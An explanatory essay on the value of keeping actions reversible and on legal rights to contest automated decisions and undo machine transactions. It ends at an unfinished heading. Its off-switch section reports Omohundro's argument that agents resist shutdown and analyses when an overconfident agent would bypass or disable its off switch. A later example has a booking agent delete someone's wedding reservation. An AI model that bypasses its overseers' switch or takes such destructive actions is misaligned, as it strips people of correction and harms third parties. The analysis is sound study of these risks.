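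Fisher thought this was the same as the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of business investment. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* corrects him by splitting the investment version into the value of new information and the value of postponement. In the example, information is worth 48 and postponement is worth −6, which gives the net figure of 42.

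Waiting has this value only if the company will learn something in the meantime. Otherwise, the delay costs 6 and gains nothing. Estimates of how much option value matters vary widely. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes work by Bulte and colleagues on Costa Rican forests, where option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than disagreements about what forests are worth. It also describes a survey by Corrigan and colleagues of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The cost of committing now instead of learning for another year came to more than three-quarters of the average amount people would pay.

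Instead of waiting, the company can act at once and undo the transaction if it turns out badly. Let *c* be the total loss from a bad transaction that the company undoes, including the harm done before anyone steps in, the cost of the repair and any damage that remains. Acting at once is worth 60 − 0.4*c*, which is better than waiting when *c* is below 15.

| What the company can do about a bad transaction | Total loss *c* | Value of acting at once |
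|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 12 |
| Stop it after 40 per cent of the harm | 48 | 40.8 |
| Stop it and restore most of what changed | 15 | 54 |
| Undo it almost immediately | 5 | 58 |

A stop control helps a lot here, but without restoration the company still does worse than if it had waited. The figures in the table also depend on the company noticing every bad transaction. If it loses the full 120 on each one it misses, then even with *c* at 5, acting at once beats waiting only if the company catches more than about 91 per cent of the bad transactions.

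The calculation changes when someone else bears the loss. If the company keeps the gain of 100 but a customer suffers the loss of 120, acting at once is worth 60 to the company and waiting is worth 54, so the company has no financial reason to wait or to pay for an undo function. If the customer can contest the transaction and recover her loss, acting at once is again worth only 12 to the company. The right to challenge an action can therefore give a company a reason to make its actions reversible.

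### When an agent would leave its off switch alone

An agent can also be the one deciding whether to wait. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple model with one human and one robot to work out when this reason disappears. The robot moves first and has three choices:

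- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth *U* to her.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

The robot aims only to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain about *U*. In the basic version, the human knows *U* and allows the action exactly when it would not harm her. The robot loses nothing by waiting, the switch works, and they play once.

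Under these assumptions, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] and the better of the other two choices is worth max(E[*U*], 0). This is the forest problem again, except that the information comes from the human's decision instead of a year's delay. With the figures from the transaction, waiting is worth 60 and acting at once is worth 12. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. If delay reduced the gain of 100, waiting would still be better as long as the gain stayed above 20.

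The advantage of waiting disappears if the robot is certain. Suppose it is sure that *U* is 100. If the human never makes mistakes, she will allow the action, so waiting and acting are worth the same. But if she would wrongly refuse one time in a hundred, waiting is worth 99 and the robot does better to bypass her. Certainty has this effect even when it is unjustified, so an agent that is confidently wrong would also bypass the person who could correct it.

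A moderately reliable supervisor is useful to a robot that is unsure whether its action is good, but not to one that is very confident. In the example, if the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, regardless of what is at stake, waiting is worth 60 − 108*e*. That is better than acting at once as long as she is wrong less than 44 per cent of the time. If the robot's confidence that the action is good rises from 60 to 99 per cent, she must be wrong less than about 1.2 per cent of the time for waiting to be better.

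Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. The human allows the action with probability π(*U*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

The first term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how strongly her answers respond to the real value of the action. The second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled its best guess at random, where Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules it. The robot should wait only when Δ is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler a big red button, because it has little doubt about what it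 should do and the toddler's use of the button would give almost no evidence about whether it was driving badly.

Human approval in general likewise has option value only if the supervisor's answers depend on whether the action is good. A supervisor who approves everything leaves the transaction worth 12, the same as if nobody had asked her, and one who decides by tossing a coin reduces it to 6.

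An overconfident agent is hard to correct, but a designer cannot solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident agent is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced this value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human errors and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. It also criticises the bell curve and the error model above as usually unrealistic.

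Three assumptions limit how far these results support human control of real agents. First, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot could learn *U* another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out and then decide. Second, the game gives switching off a value of 0 because the robot has not yet done anything. It therefore models approval before an action, whereas stopping an agent halfway through would leave part of the harm in place, as in the second row of the table. Third, the person with the switch is the person whose interests count, so a customer affected by someone else's agent has no move in the game.

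### When an institution can no longer do without the system

People can gradually lose the option to stop or change a system as they use it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people rarely know a technology's harmful effects while they can still easily change it to avoid them. Early on, the harms have not appeared, and by the time they do, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict the problems with air pollution and leaded petrol. Later the problems were obvious, but too much else had come to depend on cars as they were. Collingridge called this dependence entrenchment.

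Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve the dilemma of control, so people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can repair that damage at low cost. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features that he thought made correction harder: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure. Several small systems may cost more to run than one large one, but an organisation can change or abandon one of them while the others keep running.

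A benefits agency might become dependent on software it introduces to assess claims. The agency receives 1,000 claims a week and employs 40 officers, who can each assess 25. When it introduces the software, it could go back to manual assessment within days. Five years later, when an auditor finds that 5 per cent of the decisions are wrong, only four officers still know how to assess a claim by hand. The claim form no longer asks for facts that the software doesn't use, and the housing department relies on the software's results to set rents.

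If the agency switches the software off, its officers can assess 100 claims a week and the other 900 people get no decision. If it leaves the software running, about 50 people a week get a wrong decision. The agency also has some 13,000 past decisions to correct, and it may no longer have the facts it needs to do so. The managers have the same legal power to stop the software as they had in the first year, but using it would now do more immediate damage than the fault does. A claimant can still win an appeal if one of the four officers is free to hear it.

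The agency could have kept the option open by collecting the extra facts, assessing some claims by hand each week and making sure the housing department could manage without the software. All of that costs money, and Croy's main objection is that nobody can say how much an organisation should spend on being able to correct a technology's harms if those harms can't be predicted early on. Mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial, and the money could have gone towards the technology's purpose. Croy concludes that developers need some ability to predict, and that some, but not necessarily all, of the options they pursue should be easy to correct.

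The objection is a good argument against a general rule that everything should be easy to correct. It is weaker for a benefits system than for the car in 1908, because agencies have long experience of wrong data, misapplied rules and claimants who don't receive their letters. They can estimate the damage from those errors, even if they can't predict every new fault in the software. Collingridge's advice is most useful for the faults an agency can't predict and will discover only once it depends on the system.

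### Fitting detection, review and repair into the undo window

Even an organisation that can afford a repair may not have time for it. The undo window, *W*, opens when the action happens. The time people take to detect the problem, then to decide that the action was wrong, and then to repair it must fit inside that window:

*T*(detection) + *T*(review) + *T*(repair) ≤ *W*.

If detection takes longer than expected, the organisation has to spend less time on review or repair, and a rushed review is more likely to reach the wrong answer.

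Automation makes the condition harder to meet because more actions accumulate while people are still finding out about the first one. In a hypothetical example, a company's payment service lets it recall any payment within 30 minutes of sending it. At 9:00 the company starts paying suppliers from a list with the wrong bank details. A monitoring tool raises an alert at 9:12, and an employee confirms the mistake and stops the payments at 9:22. Staff can recall five payments a minute.

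A clerk making one payment every five minutes will have made five by 9:22. Staff can recall them all by 9:23, before the first undo window closes at 9:30. An agent making 20 payments a minute will have made 440 by 9:22. Staff can recall about 150 of them before the last window closes at 9:52, leaving about 290 that can't be recalled. The undo window, the alert and the employee's response are the same in both cases.

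If the alert paused the agent automatically, the agent would make only 240 payments. Staff could recall about 100 of them after the review, leaving 140 that could no longer be recalled. If staff had a tool that recalled all the payments together in two minutes, they would recover all 440 by 9:24, even without the automatic pause. A faster reviewer would also help, but the slowest part of the process in this example is recalling payments one at a time. If staff recall payments more slowly than the agent makes them, the recall window can be long enough to correct one mistake but far too short to correct several hundred.

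The suppliers are in a worse position than the company. A supplier who expects payment by the end of the month won't notice for weeks that the money went elsewhere, so she can't complain within the 30-minute window. She depends on the company's monitoring to get the payment recalled. After the window closes, the company can still compensate her with a second payment, as long as she can prove the debt and the company can pay.

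### When irreversible losses lie on both sides

The case for keeping actions reversible assumes that some actions are reversible and others are not. Sunstein objects that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how people describe it. A company can recall a payment and restore the balance, but the money was still missing for 20 minutes.

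Doing nothing can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein gives the example of a seemingly cautious order to stop the use of a logging road. If the order prevents foresters from removing diseased trees, the infection may spread through the forest. Pausing an AI agent can cause similar harm. A security agent that waits for approval before it disconnects a computer may give an intruder time to copy the files, and no later action can reverse that loss. Sunstein argues that a rule against all risks of irreversible loss would forbid every option, including doing nothing.

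Reversibility still matters, but together these two points rule out simply preferring whichever choice looks reversible. The decision should depend on how large the loss is and how difficult or expensive it would be to repair. Sunstein himself treats reversal as a continuum, from easy and inexpensive to difficult and expensive, and notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't call for special precautions. The 20 minutes without the money would matter a great deal if the company's wage payments bounced, but hardly at all if it had no bills to pay in that time.

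On this view, an organisation should pay for reversibility when it costs less than the loss the organisation can expect to avoid. Let *p* be the probability that an action is a mistake that someone will catch in time, *L* the loss if nobody can undo it and *c* the total loss if somebody does. Reversibility is worth up to *p*(*L* − *c*) per action. Suppose a firm keeps deleted files for 30 days. If one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake that someone catches in that time, and a lost file costs the firm $200 but a recovered one only $20, keeping the files is worth up to 18 cents per deletion. If the files are temporary copies that software can recreate for less than the cost of recovering them, keeping them is worth nothing. If losing a live database would cost $500,000 and restoring it would cost $20,000, being able to restore it is worth up to $48 per deletion, even if only one deletion in 10,000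 is a mistake caught in time.

Making sacrifices to keep an action reversible is also a poor choice when nobody will learn anything useful while it can still be undone, or when delay destroys most of the benefit. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can eliminate an opportunity altogether as well as gradually reduce its benefits. Sometimes people need an action to be final. A seller may refuse to ship goods while the buyer can still recall the payment, and a patient who asks a clinic to delete her photographs does not want the clinic to keep a recoverable copy for a year. Sunstein calls the general advantage of giving up flexibility "precommitment value".

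The formula is least reliable when *L* is not a sum of money. Sunstein argues that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are irreversible in a further sense because nothing else could replace what was lost. People still make trade-offs involving such things, but paying their cash value does not restore them. A family's home or the privacy of someone's medical history can be irreplaceable in the same way. An organisation that counts only its likely compensation payments as *L* will spend too little on preventing these losses.

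It also matters who bears the burden of keeping a decision reversible. If a benefits agency holds every payment for two days so that it can cancel the fraudulent ones, it protects its own money by making claimants wait, including those without savings. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping an option open may fall mostly on the people least able to bear it.

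## Legal rights to challenge an automated decision

People do not always receive what statutes and court rulings entitle them to. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that a credit-rating company had not properly explained the automated assessment that led a phone operator to refuse a customer a €10-a-month contract. The company provided nothing further, and the enforcement authority refused to act because it thought the company had done enough. The dispute was still going on in February 2025, when the EU Court of Justice ruled on it.

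Most of these laws entitle people to an explanation or a review of the decision, but only a few require anyone to correct a wrong decision.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR covers

The best-known right is in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that has applied since May 2018. The article protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This includes decisions based on profiling, or using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The article would normally cover an automatic loan refusal but not an online shop's choice of which shoes to show first.

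An organisation may still make such a decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- she has given her explicit consent.

If an organisation relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, it must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, the legislature chooses the safeguards. A benefits agency that automates its decisions under national law may therefore have to give claimants weaker safeguards than a bank must give its customers.

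When a person contests a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the organisation normally has a month to tell them what it has done about their request, and can take two more months if the case is complex. Article 22 doesn't require the organisation to suspend the decision in the meantime, or expressly require it to reverse the decision if the person is right. If the problem is a wrong fact, other parts of the GDPR let them have it corrected and stop most uses of the disputed data while the organisation checks it. Those rights don't help someone whose data are accurate but who thinks the rule behind the decision makes no sense.

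The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR excludes many decisions. The article doesn't apply if an employee considers the case properly and can change the result, even if she nearly always agrees with the software. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud, and found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic.

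This gives organisations an odd incentive to add a human before the decision, because they can avoid the duty to hear objections that way, even though that human may never hear from the person affected. The legal test does not depend on whether the added human catches the machine's errors, which is a question for experiments.

### Two rulings on credit scores

Organisations often divide a decision between them, which makes it harder to say who made it. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked the agency to explain the score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to say which factors it used or how it weighted them, claiming this was a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

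The EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, a credit agency could say it had made no decision, and a bank using the score could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. The Court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation breaks it by making a forbidden decision even if the person never objects.

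This closes a gap in the law, but it can send her to SCHUFA, which can correct the score but can't make the loan. The GDPR requires an agency that corrects data to tell the organisations that received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it doesn't require the bank to reopen her application. She may have to apply again, perhaps at a higher interest rate. The ruling also leaves room to argue over what "draws strongly" means. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, as the German court had described, is probably covered, but a bank that lends to four in ten such applicants has a better argument that its staff made the decision.

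*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the case about the phone contract, settled what an explanation must contain. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court held that this means the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, since few people could understand it, nor would a detailed account of every computing step. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

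That is a counterfactual explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues showed that such an explanation can't by itself prove a decision wrong. But the Court wanted the explanation to help people contest decisions, and a customer who learns that the company would have accepted her at a different address knows to question the use of her address.

A company can't defeat the right simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. National law can't bypass this weighing by always protecting the secret.

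### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may make them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reprints the Commission's wording with the member states' edits.

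AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission was abandoning a general ban. "Allowed only if" and "forbidden unless" are logically equivalent, so the new opening only sounds more permissive, and the three exceptions remained. The change to "necessary" would probably matter more in practice. Suppose a lender receives 80 applications a day and has enough staff to decide them all by hand. At present, a rejected applicant can argue that automation is convenient for the lender but not necessary. Under the proposal, having enough staff would no longer count against the lender. The Commission did say that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one, but that comparison does not include human decision-making.

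EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The Commission's draft would have kept the right to contest a decision made under a contract, but it would have let organisations make more decisions without a human, leaving more people to rely on that right afterwards.

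The member states' compromise text of February 2026 appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By 22 June a version of it had returned in a draft negotiating mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). This draft went back to the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, and it kept human intervention and the right to contest. But its explanatory notes kept the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision that a human could make.

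EU ambassadors agreed the Council's final mandate on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* summarises the mandate's main GDPR changes, including those on pseudonymised data and AI training, but does not mention automated decisions. The June draft shows where governments stood on Article 22 four months earlier, so it is only indirect evidence of the wording they agreed in October.

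None of this is law yet. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Parliament has no position and faces more than 1,000 amendments. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to adopt a position in February, after which it can start negotiating with the Council. He also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. Until the institutions agree on a final version, the current Article 22 and both rulings apply.

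The Omnibus could also make explanations harder to get. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse, or charge for, requests from people who abuse their right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender could then have questioned the motives of a rejected borrower who requested her file to challenge the refusal. The June draft was more careful because it required the organisation to demonstrate abusive intent. But its examples of abuse included requests meant to adversely affect a court case, and a company could try to use that example against someone suing it.

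### The AI Act's powers of override and explanation

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems more directly, with the strictest duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems used to select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide on public benefits. Two of its articles are relevant to challenging automated decisions, and they benefit different groups of people.

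Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, notice faults and resist the tendency to trust it too much. Supervisors must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. The organisation using the system must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

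Article 14 gives these powers of override and interruption to the operator's side. A claimant can ask a caseworker at a benefits agency to discard a wrong result, but the article gives the claimant no right to an answer. Even if the caseworker changes the refusal to an approval, that doesn't reconnect the electricity the claimant lost while she had no money.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision and its main elements. The right covers most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, provided that the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a human made the decision with the system's help. Someone whose case an official reviewed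 can therefore use Article 86, although she may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions.

But Article 86 doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision, and it sets no deadline for the explanation. If the benefits agency tells the claimant that its software treated a one-off payment as monthly income, the agency has met its duty under the article. To have the decision changed, she must find a right of appeal in other law, such as national social security rules. The Act also lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules on AI systems but doesn't decide her claim.

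The 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the amendment has been in force since July, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

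Article 86's starting date is less clear. The article is in a separate chapter on enforcement, so a literal reading leaves the date at 2 August 2026. But the right to an explanation exists only for systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those delayed. A person who asks for an explanation before December 2027 can expect the organisation to argue that its system isn't legally high-risk yet. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them is also delayed, and without that notice many people wouldn't know to ask.

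### Where EU law requires a correction

Two other EU laws require more than an explanation. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must tell the user why and whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds to find the decision unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the reviews, and the platform can't decide complaints by automated means alone.

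The right to complain doesn't depend on whether a machine made the original decision, so the user doesn't have to show that it was "solely" automated. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. A user can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, free or for a small fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform must generally engage with it in good faith but doesn't have to follow its ruling. The user can still go to court.

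Removals are relatively easy to reverse because the platform usually still has the post, but it can't restore the lost audience. If a platform deletes a candidate's post two days before an election and restores it a week later after she successfully complains, the post is back too late to reach the readers she wanted. The Act doesn't suspend removals while the platform reviews them, and suspending them would also keep harmful posts online.

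The Platform Work Directive (2024) protects couriers, drivers and others who work through apps, including many who are self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports, and speak to a contact person with the authority to discuss it. The platform must give written reasons for the most serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, by the day they take effect. If a worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a detailed written reply.

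If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must rectify it or, where that isn't possible, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, which can include changing the system or no longer using it. This is the only law compared here that provides for both rectification and compensation and links an individual worker's complaint to fixing the system.

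The time limits can conflict, however. The platform has two weeks from the worker's request to reply, but it must rectify the decision within two weeks of making it. Suppose it suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on the 8th. Its reply is due by the 22nd, but a correction would be due by the 15th. National legislatures or courts will have to resolve this and decide whether the platform owes her the pay she lost while suspended. If she usually earns €90 a day and misses ten days' work, reactivating her account doesn't replace the €900. The directive expressly requires compensation only when rectification is impossible, so the platform could argue that reactivation was enough.

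Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. A worker in a country that missed the deadline generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company and has to wait for national legislation.

### Different choices outside the EU

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced most of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make solely automated decisions on any ordinary legal basis, with tighter limits if the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must give anyone affected by a significant decision information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act keeps the right to challenge a decision but removes most of Article 22's prohibition, which also protected people who never complain.

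Rules from California's privacy regulator generally let people opt out of automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business must tell people about the technology beforehand and, on request, explain how it worked in their case. It can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use the technology for these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

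Opting out is better than appealing for someone who knows in advance that software tends to misjudge her, because it prevents the loss. An appeal is more useful if she learns of a problem only when she is refused. A business that offers appeals can deny her the opt-out, so she may not get to choose between them.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but never applied it. It would have required deployers of high-risk AI to let people correct wrong data and appeal adverse decisions, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it that May with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, when technology materially influences an adverse decision, the person affected is entitled to a plain explanation within 30 days. They can also correct inaccurate personal data and ask for meaningful human review, but the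 business has to provide that review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable, so cost can sometimes limit this right.

Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to have solely automated decisions reviewed, including those that define their consumer or credit profile. The version passed in 2018 required a natural person to carry out the review. The government removed that requirement before the law took effect, and in 2019 the president vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it. A company can therefore try to satisfy the law by having a second program check the first. That could catch a copying error, but a second program trained on the same data may well repeat the first one's misjudgement. If the company refuses to disclose its criteria because they are commercial secrets, Brazil's data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination.

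| Law | Trigger | Explanation | Human review | Duty to correct | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 22** | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Yes, on request | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | Wrong data only; no express duty to reverse the decision | One month, extendable by two |
| **AI Act, Article 86** | Significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | Yes, on request | No | No | None stated |
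| **Digital Services Act** | Platform's decision about content or an account | Yes, with the decision | Yes, staff must supervise | Yes, if the complaint is justified | Without undue delay |
| **Platform Work Directive** | Decision about a worker that an automated system makes or supports | Yes | Yes | Yes, or compensation | Two weeks |
| **UK Act of 2025** | Significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Yes | Yes, on request | Wrong data only | One month for most requests, extendable |
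| **California's rules** | Technology replaces human judgement in a listed field | Yes, on request | Only if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Wrong data only | 45 days for most requests, extendable |
| **Colorado's 2026 law** | Technology materially influences an adverse decision | Yes | Where commercially reasonable | Wrong data only | 30 days for the explanation |
| **Brazil's data protection law** | Solely automated decision affecting a person's interests | Yes, except commercial secrets | Review, but not necessarily by a human | Wrong data only | None stated for the review |

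The duty to correct a decision is strongest where correction is easy. A platform can usually restore a post or an account itself, whereas a bank may have lent the money to someone else and an employer may have filled the job. Legislatures may have avoided requiring reversals that would harm a third person. They could have required compensation instead, as the Platform Work Directive does, but most laws leave compensation to the general rules on damages.

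### When someone else's agent causes the harm

All these rights assume that an organisation has made a decision about someone it deals with, as a lender does with an applicant. But an AI agent can harm someone its user has never met. Suppose a man asks his personal agent to book a village hall for a birthday party. The hall lets regular users edit a shared calendar. The agent finds the date taken, deletes the existing entry, which was for a woman's wedding, and books the party. By the time she discovers this, the man has paid his deposit and invited his guests.

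The woman would have difficulty using Article 22. The man's agent cancelled her wedding booking to remove an obstacle. It didn't evaluate her or her data, and the hall didn't decide to cancel. Because the man is a private individual, the GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activity may cover him, although its limits are uncertain when his agent changes other people's records. The AI Act's duties for organisations that use AI don't apply to personal, non-professional use, and booking a hall isn't on its list of high-risk uses. The woman isn't a platform worker, and no online platform has moderated her content. The American rules wouldn't help her either, because nobody used technology to decide whether she could have a loan, a job or anything else on their lists.

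The GDPR does give her some rights against the hall. It requires organisations to protect personal data against accidental loss and, where appropriate, to be able to restore access to the data promptly. If the hall keeps a backup of its calendar, it can prove that she booked first. But the hall has this duty whether or not she complains, and restoring the entry only shows that two families have booked the same day, with no reviewer responsible for choosing between them.

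She might not find out in time, either. An organisation has to tell people about a data breach only if the breach is likely to pose a high risk to their rights and freedoms. At present it must also report less serious breaches to the data protection authority, unless they are unlikely to pose any risk. Cornelißen explains that under the Council's October mandate, it would have to report only high-risk breaches to the authority, within 96 hours instead of 72. A hall that lost one calendar entry could reasonably conclude it had nothing to report.

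If a rival business had sent the agent, the household exemption wouldn't apply, but she would still have to show that the deletion was a decision about her and not a side effect of a decision about something else. Her better claims are against the hall for breaking its contract and perhaps against the man for the damage his agent caused. Those claims don't depend on whether a decision was automated, but she can't bring a claim against the man until she knows the agent was his.

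## Legal rules for undoing transactions made by machines

The woman who lost her wedding booking couldn't use the laws on automated decisions because nobody had made a decision about her. The laws on contracts, payments and securities trading apply to transactions instead, and some of them let a person undo one that a machine made by mistake. But the other party, such as a seller who has shipped goods or a trader who has already spent the proceeds of a sale, needs to know that the deal will stand. Lawyers call this finality, and each rule that allows a reversal also protects it to some extent.

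### Typing 1,000 instead of 100

Suppose a man wants 100 notebooks from an online shop, types 1,000 by accident and presses "order". A human shop assistant might have asked whether he meant 1,000, but the shop's software accepts the order at once. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, may let him undo the order. Every US state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

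Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of an error he made in dealing with someone else's software if the software gave him no chance to prevent or correct it. When he learns of the error, he must also meet three conditions:

- He promptly tells the shop about the mistake and says that he didn't intend to be bound by the order.
- He takes reasonable steps to return the notebooks, or destroys them if the shop tells him to.
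- He has not used the notebooks or received any benefit from them.

The last condition protects the shop most. If he had bought a digital market report instead, access alone could count as a benefit, because he couldn't give back what he had learned. The shop can also keep section 10 from applying by showing a confirmation screen before it accepts the order. It can't exclude the rule in its terms of sale, so it has a good reason to add the screen.

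Section 10 is much less useful when the buyer's own software makes the mistake. Suppose a woman gives an AI agent her card details and asks it to buy a dishwasher 45 centimetres wide, but it orders a 60-centimetre model. She made no error in dealing with the shop's software, so section 10 doesn't apply. The Act treats her agent as her tool, which makes the order hers. It also allows two machines to form a contract even if nobody reads the terms. A confirmation screen wouldn't have helped, since the agent could have clicked through it.

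The remaining option is the general law of mistake. When only one party was mistaken, American courts usually release that party from the contract only if the mistake was serious and either the other party had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A shop that receives an order for one ordinary dishwasher has no reason to suspect a mistake.

### When the other side should have noticed

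The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user cannot avoid this attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

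However, Article 8 bars the other party from relying on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the woman's agent ordered 60 dishwashers for a one-bedroom flat, the shop should probably have known that she didn't expect the order. But the shop could hold her to an order for a single dishwasher that was too wide.

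Unlike section 10, Article 8 covers mistakes by the user's own system, including programming faults and interference by outsiders. It sets no time limit and applies with or without a confirmation screen. But the parties can agree to exclude it, which a large seller could do in its standard terms. It is also optional for countries that enact the rest of the model law. According to the UNCITRAL (2025) guide, the drafters thought existing contract law could deal with unexpected output, and that a special rule might interfere with it.

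Deciding what the other party knew is difficult when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, whose systems had malfunctioned. B2C2's trading program had sold ether to other customers for about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said completed trades were irreversible. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and believed, found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake, and held that Quoine had broken its contract.

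Article 8 might lead to a different result because it also covers what the other party should have known, and a price 250 times too high is easy to notice. B2C2 could reply that the parties excluded the article by agreeing to the irreversibility clause. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on how to establish a person's state of mind in such cases, but left the question to judges.

### Whether the payment was authorised

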